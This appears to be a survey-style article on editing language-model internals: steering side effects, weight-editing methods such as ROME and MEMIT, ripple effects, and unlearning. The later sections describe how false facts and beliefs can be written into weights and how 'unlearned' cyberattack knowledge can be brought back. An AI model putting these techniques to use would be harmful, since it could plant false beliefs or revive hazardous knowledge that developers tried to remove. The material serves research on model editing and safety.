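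The similarity between two concepts' directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in how steering one concept affected the other. One reason is that the similarity is the same whichever concept is steered, but the side effects can differ. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs that affected each other, one effect was an increase and the other a decrease.

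The researchers' own forecast takes the later layers into account. From ordinary text, without any steering, they learn a table W that predicts a later layer's activation from the activation at the steered layer. They also train a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted side effect of steering along v is

(Wv) · r

In the earlier example, W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), so the method predicts an effect of 0.5 on a behaviour read along (0, 1). Comparing the two directions without W would predict zero. In the tenth of cases where the method predicted the largest effects, it was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 50 to 58 per cent of the time.

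The forecast was less good at predicting which behaviours would change most. A better guide was which behaviours tend to change regardless of what is steered, but learning that requires steering experiments. The forecast is useful for choosing what to test first, but it can't replace the tests, because roughly a quarter of even its strongest predictions got the direction of the change wrong.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) made similar predictions for 300 individual features from each of four models. Duan measured how consistently steering a feature changed the output across texts, and how many later features it disturbed relative to the size of its effect. The predictions used only information available before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary. This similarity was the best single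 predictor in GPT-2 small, as the overlap explanation would suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of disturbance was how strongly the feature's direction acts on the output words directly. No predictor worked very well in Gemma 2 2B.

Duan then used the forecasts to choose among features that hadn't been used to make them. In Llama, for the same size of effect, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than those predicted to be messy, but they weren't significantly more consistent. In Gemma, they disturbed about 4 per cent fewer. Disturbing a later feature doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour noticeably, and such a ranking helps only when several features could be used to make the same correction.

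## Rewriting a stored fact in the weights

If a model gives the wrong city for a tower, the correction should last and apply to every user. This requires changing the weights, because steering works only while someone is applying it.

Researchers who study knowledge editing write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit should replace the object and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers often test their methods on false replacements, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris, because the model is unlikely to give the new answer before the edit.

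### A layer as a memory

The best-known editing methods change a feed-forward block, which adds the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … to the residual stream, with one term for each neuron. If k is the list of all the a's, and W is the matrix with the w's as its columns, the same sum is

v = Wk

Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that returns a value v for each key k. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the neurons' activations form a key that identifies the tower, and the block returns a value containing some of what the model has learned about it. In 2021, Geva and colleagues had analyzed neurons one at a time. Meng and colleagues' key is the pattern across all the neurons, so no single neuron has to store the tower's location.

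Most language models process text from left to right. At the end of "Space Needle", the model hasn't yet reached the words that show whether the question is about the tower's city or its height. The key is therefore the same for both questions, so an edit that replaces its value can affect other facts about the tower.

### Causal tracing

To choose a block to edit, Meng and colleagues extended their Space Needle test to 1,000 factual statements. They scrambled each subject's name by adding noise to the vectors representing it, and measured the importance of each restored activation as

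effect = P(right answer, one activation restored) − P(right answer, noise only)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve the model's stored information about a subject, and that attention in later layers copies that information to the position where the answer appears. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one of these blocks.

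### Computing the change

ROME first finds the key, k\*. Because the activations also depend on any text before the subject, it puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", records k at the last token each time, and averages the results.

Next it uses gradient descent to find the new value, a vector v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. No weights change during this step.

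Finally, ROME changes W so that k\* returns v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which keys ordinary text produces. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row (a rank-one matrix). Adding it makes k\* return v\* while disturbing the values of ordinary keys as little as possible.

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so each key's current value is the key itself. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and its new value is (0, 1). The value must change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the formula gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

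| Key | Overlap with the edited key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited one, so its value stays the same. The last key might belong to another tower in Seattle, and its value changes by 0.6 times as much as the edited one, although nobody meant to edit it.

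In practice C is not the identity, and it reduces such errors for common keys but increases them for rare ones. If C were ten times as large along (0.6, 0.8) as at right angles to it, the value for that key would end up at about (0.51, 0.89), close to where it started. But the value for (0, 1), which the first edit did not change, would move to about (0.64, 0.36).

Estimating C used to be the slowest step. The usual procedure runs 44 million tokens through the model, which takes about 36 hours on one graphics processor for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that using less than 0.3 per cent of those tokens gave nearly the same results, so editing a new model can begin within minutes.

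Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, inserting them one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached 100 per cent on the original prompts, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

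### Many facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can edit thousands together. It puts all the new keys into a matrix K₁ and computes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W. R contains the differences between the desired values and those the layer currently returns. C₀ describes ordinary keys, like C, but is multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old memories count.

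*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT only makes the error small, which allows a single formula for a whole batch of edits. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the value for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first computes a target activation for the output of layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current activation and the target, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the layers above.

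After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, and in 88.6 per cent when the prompts were reworded. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row instead left both figures at about 50 per cent.

### Using only the free directions

MEMIT trades new facts off against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead confine the change to directions that the keys of preserved facts don't use. They estimate those keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the unused directions. The change to W is then

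Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also meant to protect. The identity matrix I keeps the change small. P maps every preserved key to zero, so the edited weights still return the same values for those keys.

In the example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the key to preserve. The only free direction is then (0.8, −0.6). Without the I term, the edit gives (1, 0) its new value and leaves the value for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but it moves the value for (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). If (0, 1) also had to be preserved, no free direction would remain and the edit would be impossible.

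A real key has far more numbers (16,384 in GPT-J), which leaves more room for free directions. But real keys extend at least slightly along almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the keys' extent along it is below a small cut-off. This makes the protection approximate.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. The model kept its old answers for similar subjects 67.9 per cent of the time with AlphaEdit and 51.6 per cent with MEMIT, compared with 89.5 per cent before editing, so preserving a sample of keys didn't preserve all the neighbouring facts. On GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was already 98.6 per cent, so AlphaEdit had little room to improve on it.

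Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly matched the original paper's scores on the models it tested and got good scores on Qwen 2.5 3B. But on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, the new answer was more probable than the old one less than half the time. They suspect that AlphaEdit does poorly on Gemma 2 because the model rescales each feed-forward block's output before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added unchanged.

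### Corrections outside the weights

A person can also correct a fact without changing the original weights, for example by keeping an external store of corrections. When a question matches an entry, the system uses that entry instead of what the model learned in training. SERAC, from 2022, sends such questions through a separate set of parameters, while GRACE and WISE attach memory modules to the model. Someone can withdraw a correction by deleting its entry, but the method depends on recognising which questions each entry applies to.

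The simplest alternative is to write "The Space Needle is in Paris" in the prompt. Anyone can read that correction, but it lasts only while the sentence is in the prompt.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME suggests that a researcher can edit a fact by finding the layer that stores it and overwriting it there. If so, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing located the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, tracing each fact and then editing it at several layers.

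Tracing a fact to a layer did not predict whether editing that layer would change the fact. At most layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero, and at layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

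ROME succeeded so often at nearly every layer that tracing had little variation to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tested reworded prompts, another model or other editing methods. On related tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

Their suggested explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all layers add to the same residual stream. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact. Tracing helped identify the feed-forward blocks and the last token of the subject as good places to edit on average, but it can't show which layer to edit for a particular fact. Some researchers now skip it. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, tries to edit moral judgements by applying ROME at a default layer.

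A knowledge edit therefore differs from the radiologist's change to "bone spur", which intervenes on a known concept. ROME computes a vector that makes "Paris" likely, without looking for a stored "Seattle". It writes that vector into a layer that may not be where the model got "Seattle" from, so the old association may survive elsewhere. A record that reads "Space Needle: Seattle → Paris" describes the intended result, but the vector that produces it has no name. A reviewer may at least be able to find the change, because *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's updates to identify the edited layer.

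### Success under realistic conditions

Most of the scores above compare two probabilities, so an edit counts as successful if "Paris" becomes more likely than "Seattle", even if the model would write something else. Other common tests check the words of the answer but give the model a lot of help. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well edited models perform without that help.

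One study collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and tested edits on questions each model had got wrong, so the edits targeted real mistakes. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent under the usual tests.

One question was "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the answer was "Horacio Coppola". In the usual test, researchers supply the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each new one, a practice called teacher forcing. If the model gets "Horacio" wrong, it still receives "Horacio" before predicting the surname. Researchers also use the same prompt for the edit and the test, give credit for partly correct answers, and cut off the output at the length of the right answer.

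The table shows how success rates (in percent) fell on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B as Yang and colleagues removed these aids. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100 | 90.8 |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 |
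| No credit for partly correct answers | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 |
| No cut-off at the right length | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

For most of these methods, the last step did the most damage. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, repeating it or adding something irrelevant or false. One model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize and then kept repeating his name. The strictest figures may therefore understate how often the new fact reached the output, although a model that keeps repeating a name isn't properly repaired.

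The new questions were somewhat harder than the old ones, but that explains only part of the gap. Average success also fell, from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent, when Yang and colleagues used the realistic test on the false facts that Meng and colleagues had introduced to test ROME.

Success also varied widely between methods around the 38.5 per cent average. GRACE and WISE, which store edits externally, succeeded 1.2 and 21.6 per cent of the time, much less often than methods that change the weights. Across three models, ROME corrected between 55 and 70 per cent of the mistakes, and a simple form of fine-tuning corrected 56 to 61 per cent. For fixing a single mistake, ROME therefore had little or no advantage over fine-tuning on two of the three models. Yang and colleagues didn't test putting the fact in the prompt, which they say may work better for answering questions. When they made 1,000 edits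 in a row to the same model, average success fell to about 10 per cent.

Suresh and Hariharan found a similar gap between probabilities and text. AlphaEdit's probability scores matched those in the original paper, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. Replacing faulty text-generation code improved the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the editing or another fault in the code was responsible.

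### Models that fill in blanks

Researchers designed these methods for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in blanks, as Steerling does, and many of them let each position use text on both sides.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared each with a left-to-right model of similar size. In both kinds of model, the best place to edit was the feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Edits with one-token answers also worked well, but edits with longer answers did not. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the new answer, with 200 facts for each answer length.

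| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, repaired | Qwen 2.5 | Dream | Dream, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

Suppose the new answer is "Inter Miami". The adapted method searches for a value that makes the model predict both words while both positions are blank. But the model usually fills in one word and then predicts the other with the first one visible, which the search didn't cover. Park and Jo tested edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from blanks. When they revealed the first correct token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the answer's length.

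The repair changes the search for the value to include partly filled answers, with randomly chosen positions already revealed. The weight update stays the same. The problem had not shown up on the usual benchmark because about 98 per cent of its answers are a single token in LLaDA.

Even with the repair, LLaDA produced the new four-token answer for only 36 per cent of reworded prompts. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) offer an explanation in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. In a diffusion model, unlike a left-to-right one, the key for "Space Needle" can depend on the words that follow it. They found that the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's position. "Is located in" and "can be found in" therefore produce different keys, and an edit based on one may not work for the other.

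Their method averages the key over many versions of the sentence, some with different surrounding text and some with part of the relation hidden, and finds one value that works for all of them. It also adds a reverse edit from the new object back to the subject. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream, while published editing methods for left-to-right models gained less than three points. On Yang and colleagues' questions, which require the model to write its own answer, 32.5 per cent of LLaDA's wrong answers and 44.6 per cent of Dream's became at least partly correct.

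## What else changes when a fact is edited

A model can give the edited answer to every wording of the question and still be inconsistent. Papers on knowledge editing use the term "ripple effects" for two opposite problems. A *required consequence* (another answer that should change because the edited fact changed) may stay the same, or the model's answer about an unrelated fact may change.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

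Suppose someone edits a model so that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then asks it some other questions.

| Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | Changes from France to Italy |
| Which river is it near? | Changes from the Seine to the Tiber |
| What time zone is it in? | Stays the same, because Paris and Rome share one |
| Whose name does it bear? | Stays Gustave Eiffel |
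| Which city is the Louvre in? | Stays Paris |
| Where did the tower stand in 1889? | Disputed |
| Which city held the 1889 World's Fair? | Disputed |

The last two depend on how the tower came to be in Rome. If somebody moved it there last year, its history in Paris stays the same. If it has always stood in Rome, the fair it was built for may have taken place there too. The edit contains only a subject, a relation and an object, so it doesn't specify which history is true.

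Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, describe an edit that allows two outcomes even under strict logic. The edit makes two people siblings, and siblings have the same father. The model could list either person's father as the father of both, depending on which man adopted the other's child. The two outcomes can't both be true, and nothing in the edit favours one over the other. They credit an earlier paper, *EVEDIT* (2024), with pointing out that this ambiguity can't be resolved in the usual task setup. Their system records both options so that a person or another program can choose.

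It is easier to judge what else should change when an edit corrects a real mistake, because the answers to all the other questions can be checked against the real world. In tests that use false facts, the "right" answers depend partly on which imaginary world someone chose.

### Consequences that fail to follow

Two early benchmarks tested whether required consequences follow. MQuAKE, from 2023, asks questions that join an edited fact to others, such as which language people speak in the country where the tower stands. RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers more kinds of question:

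- *Logic:* facts that follow from the new one by a rule. If the US president changes, so does the first lady.
- *Reasoning:* questions that combine the new fact with another, as in MQuAKE.
- *Other names:* the same fact when the question calls the tower "the Iron Lady".
- *Other relations:* facts about the same subject that should stay, such as the tower's height.
- *Other answers:* where a question has several right answers, the ones that should survive. Giving someone a new sibling shouldn't delete the old ones.

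Models scored worst on logic, at around 20 per cent. After an edit that made Donald Trump president, for example, a model could still name Jill Biden as first lady. This is unsurprising because MEMIT and similar methods attach a new value to the key for one subject, and a question about the first lady produces a different key, which the edit was designed to leave alone.

ChainEdit deals with this by working out the consequences beforehand and editing them too. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for relations that often go together. They sampled 10,000 examples of each relation and looked for other paths of up to three steps between the same two things, which gave 3,120 candidate rules. They then used a language model to pick out the rules that hold generally. Under one such rule, when someone edits the identity of Alice's father, her mother is the new father's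 spouse. The system queries the model for that spouse's name, gets "Mary", and edits both of Alice's parents at once.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in per cent. The researchers undid each edit before making the next.

| Method | The edit itself | Logic | Reasoning | Other names | Other relations | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 75.7 | 38.0 | 31.2 |
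| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 65.8 | 41.9 | 37.0 |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | 98.2 | 61.5 | 39.5 | 72.5 | 39.6 | 33.0 |
| LoRA | 100 | 23.7 | 41.7 | 99.0 | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 99.9 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 97.8 | 48.2 | 33.0 |

The logic score tripled with MEMIT and nearly tripled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, so the gain comes mainly from choosing the right facts to edit and much less from the editing method.

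These scores don't show that the edited model reasons better, however.

ChainEdit writes the consequences into the weights one by one, so the logic score depends on whether its rules cover the questions. Dong and colleagues mined rules specifically for the relations in RippleEdits. Scores for reasoning, which the rules cover less directly, rose by only 3 points with MEMIT and 9 with LoRA. A rule can also be wrong in particular cases, such as a candidate rule that derives a person's nationality from their city of birth, which is usually right. The model itself supplies the new facts, so an error about the father's spouse becomes a second false statement about Alice.

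With MEMIT, adding the consequences made the original edit fail more often. Two edits about Alice have nearly the same key, and a layer can return only one value for each key. If one edit requires the value (0, 1) and the other requires (1, 0), MEMIT's formula returns roughly the average, (0.5, 0.5), which may produce neither answer. MEMIT-Merge, a variant designed for several edits to one subject, avoided most of the added failures.

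Dong and colleagues also found that RippleEdits can mark a consistent model wrong. For example, an edit might change which university someone attended, and a follow-up question might ask which city they studied in. The benchmark takes the university's location from an outside database. A model that places the university in a different city can correctly combine the new fact with its existing beliefs and still be marked wrong. The researchers therefore built versions of the test that drop such questions, rewrite them to fit the model's beliefs, or state the missing fact in the prompt.

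### Planning an edit together with its neighbours

Editing methods are usually designed either to update related facts or to protect the facts that should stay the same, but not both. Huang, Liu and colleagues measured both outcomes on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). Averaged over five methods, 62.5 per cent of the related facts were updated correctly, but 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing facts, had the highest rate of these errors, at 71.2 per cent.

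Both results depend on how close the facts' keys are to the edited one. Facts that should have stayed were more likely to change the closer their keys were. Related facts took up the edit most often at moderate closeness and less often when the keys nearly coincided. A simple inequality explains the difficulty:

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ (the most that W stretches any vector) × ‖k₁ − k₂‖

If two keys are 0.1 apart and their new values must be 2 apart, the edited matrix W has to stretch vectors in some direction by a factor of at least 20, which will disturb many other facts.

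The paper's method, JNO, draws up a list of facts that should change and another of facts that should stay, then plans all the new values together by minimising

Σ −log P(new answer | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each value vᵢ produce its intended answer. The second keeps each change small, especially where dᵢ is large, which means the key is close to the key of a fact that should not change. The third keeps the values of related facts similar, more strongly the closer their keys are, because sᵢⱼ grows with closeness. If the planned values no longer produce the intended answers, JNO does not make the edit. Otherwise, it changes the weights with AlphaEdit's formula.

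Huang and colleagues made 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of ten and without undoing any.

| Method | The edit itself | Logic | Reasoning | Other names | Other relations | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

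These scores aren't comparable with those in the ChainEdit paper, because here every method also edited the neighbouring facts. That probably explains why plain AlphaEdit already reaches 60.5 per cent on logic and why ChainEdit adds so little. JNO's advantage comes from how it plans the values, and its separate terms worked as designed. Removing the second term lowered the score for other relations from 72.4 to 56.1 per cent, and removing the third lowered the logic score from 72.1 to 61.2 per cent.

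JNO refused 3.7 per cent of the edits. When the researchers made it carry out every edit, the success rate rose to 98.9 per cent, but all the other scores fell by about six points. A refused edit can't earn points for its own consequences, so the higher logic score with refusals must come from the remaining edits. Without refusals, a few bad edits apparently damaged the results of many good ones.

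The method needs correct lists of neighbours, which it builds from rules and a language model's answers. An audit of 200 edits from each of three datasets found no errors in about 90 per cent of the neighbourhoods. For the Eiffel Tower, someone would still have to decide which list the 1889 World's Fair belongs on.

### Unrelated facts that change

Lists of neighbours can't include a fact that nobody would think to connect with the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, describe how an update to a political fact can alter a model's answer about music. Their method, CLaRE, predicts such changes before anyone edits the model, using how similarly the model represents two facts:

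score = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

Here h is the activation at the last token of the fact's subject, in the last of the middle layers where causal tracing locates factual recall. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two facts' activations. If those activations were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be 0.96, so CLaRE would predict that editing one fact disturbs the other.

The researchers tested this with five editing methods on three models, using 1,000 pairs of an edited and an unedited fact for each model. They measured how far each edit shifted the model's output scores on the unedited fact. The rank correlation between CLaRE's score and this shift was 0.80 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It was only 0.39 to 0.69 for GradSim, an older method that compares how training on each fact would change the model's weights. For changes in the probability of the original answer,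 the correlations were 0.70 to 0.85 for CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.60 for GradSim.

CLaRE also needs less computation than GradSim because it runs each fact through only part of the model. It took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for GradSim, and on Llama 3 8B it used 32 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 92. For that model, CLaRE stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, while GradSim stores 32 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. These savings let Baser and colleagues compare all 11,427 facts in their collection with one another.

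In GPT-J, the fact with the most close neighbours was Kate Winslet's British citizenship, which had similarity scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. The next three concerned Audrey Hepburn's birth, death and burial. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 per cent of its links joined facts about different subjects. A list of protected facts that covers only the edited person would miss most of these links. However, the five most connected facts all use similar phrasing ("The place of birth of…"), so some of the similarity may come from the wording.

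The correlations probably make CLaRE look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which makes ranking easier than it would be among typical pairs, most of which may hardly change. For Llama 3, a second analysis in the same paper gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for what it describes as the same pairs and measure. CLaRE also predicts the size of a change, not whether the model will give a wrong answer. It is still useful for deciding which few hundred facts to check after an edit, whereas comparing directions was less useful for steering.

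### Why damage builds up

Each edit can disturb earlier edits as well as old facts. In the two-number example of ROME, moving the Space Needle's key (1, 0) to a new value also changed the value for another tower, with key (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Editing the second tower back requires changing its value by (0.6, −0.6). This also changes the value for every other key, including the Space Needle's, by that amount times the key's overlap with (0.6, 0.8).

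| Key | Overlap with the second edit | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 1) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.52) |

The second edit fixed its target, undid about a third of the first edit, and damaged a fact that the first edit had not affected.

Over many edits, such errors add up. If each edit moves an unrelated fact's value a distance ε in a random direction, then after n edits the value is typically about ε√n from where it began. If all the edits push the same way, the distance is nε. After 2,000 edits, the error is typically about 45 times that of one edit if the directions are random, and 2,000 times if they are the same. Protecting the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, reduces ε but not to zero.

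Huang and colleagues also made 2,000 requested edits in sequence on each of two older benchmarks, again with neighbouring facts included. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Fluency measures how varied the model's text is, and it drops when the model repeats itself.

| Method | CounterFact: new answer preferred (%) | CounterFact: similar subjects unchanged (%) | Fluency | ZsRE: edits successful (%) |
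|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5 | 45.4 | 426 | 1.9 |
| MEMIT | 62.6 | 47.4 | 422 | 32.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.8 | 65.6 | 616 | 94.0 |
| SAKE | 98.7 | 74.7 | 626 | 97.9 |
| JNO | 97.9 | 76.6 | 629 | 97.1 |

On CounterFact, a model with no preference between the old and new answers would score 50 per cent, and ROME scored close to that. On ZsRE, where guessing between the two answers doesn't help, almost all of ROME's edits failed. The newer methods do far better than ROME and MEMIT, and differ much less from one another.

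Fluency is only a rough sign of general ability, and none of these scores measures whether the edited model can still do arithmetic or write code. Gu and colleagues warned in 2024 that editing can harm such abilities. The high success rates also call for caution, because earlier ones fell sharply in Yang and colleagues' realistic test. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a system should first put facts that change in an external store, and edit the weights only in small steps. That seems the sensible default for a long list of corrections.

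### Whether the old fact is gone

An edited model that answers "Rome" may still hold "Paris" somewhere in its weights. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to lose knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, instead of replacing it. Unlearning often uses different methods from knowledge editing, but in both cases the original knowledge may remain in the model.

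The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sets a strict standard for forgetting, under which the model should be equivalent to one trained without the material. It concludes that no existing method reliably meets this standard and that most only suppress the output. One way to detect suppression is to change the question. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models which seemed to have forgotten something under standard tests could still be made to recall it when researchers varied the questions and prompted strategically.

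Shone and Dunlap looked inside publicly released models that had undergone unlearning and found that most of the methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The figures here come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The models were tested on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When they had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

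The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, made text about cybersecurity act as a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. Others let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppressed it near the end, partly by making neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times stronger. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

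Superposition may explain why training tends to hide knowledge rather than delete it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small network in which concepts share space. As with steering, deleting the direction of concept B also weakens any concept A that overlaps with it. Leaving the activation alone and raising the threshold for outputting B avoids this loss. B disappears from the output while A stays intact, but lowering the threshold brings B back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related argument from information theory that the last part of a model can make its output nearly independent of a fact without limiting how much the earlier layers still represent about it.

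Recovered answers can overstate how much knowledge survives unlearning. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, further training on unrelated school maths problems raised scores on hazardous questions for five of six unlearning methods. But only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers appeared genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. In a stronger test published in 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about others that couldn't be worked out from them. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

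Facts are also spread across so many neurons that they are hard to remove cleanly. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the answer. When they did this to the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The remaining neurons still pointed to a famous Latin American writer. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome may similarly leave many of the tower's links to France in place, and these could influence any answer the edit doesn't cover.

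### Training on documents that assume the new fact

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* is meant to change those links along with the fact. A language model writes many documents that treat the new fact as true, such as travel guides to Rome that include the tower, and the developer trains the model being edited on them. The documents can mention the river, the country and the tower's history, including consequences that no list of rules contains. Writing them also requires deciding what happened in 1889, for example whether the tower was built in Rome that year.

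*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how deeply models believe facts implanted in this way. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the implanted facts became genuine beliefs "sometimes—but not always".

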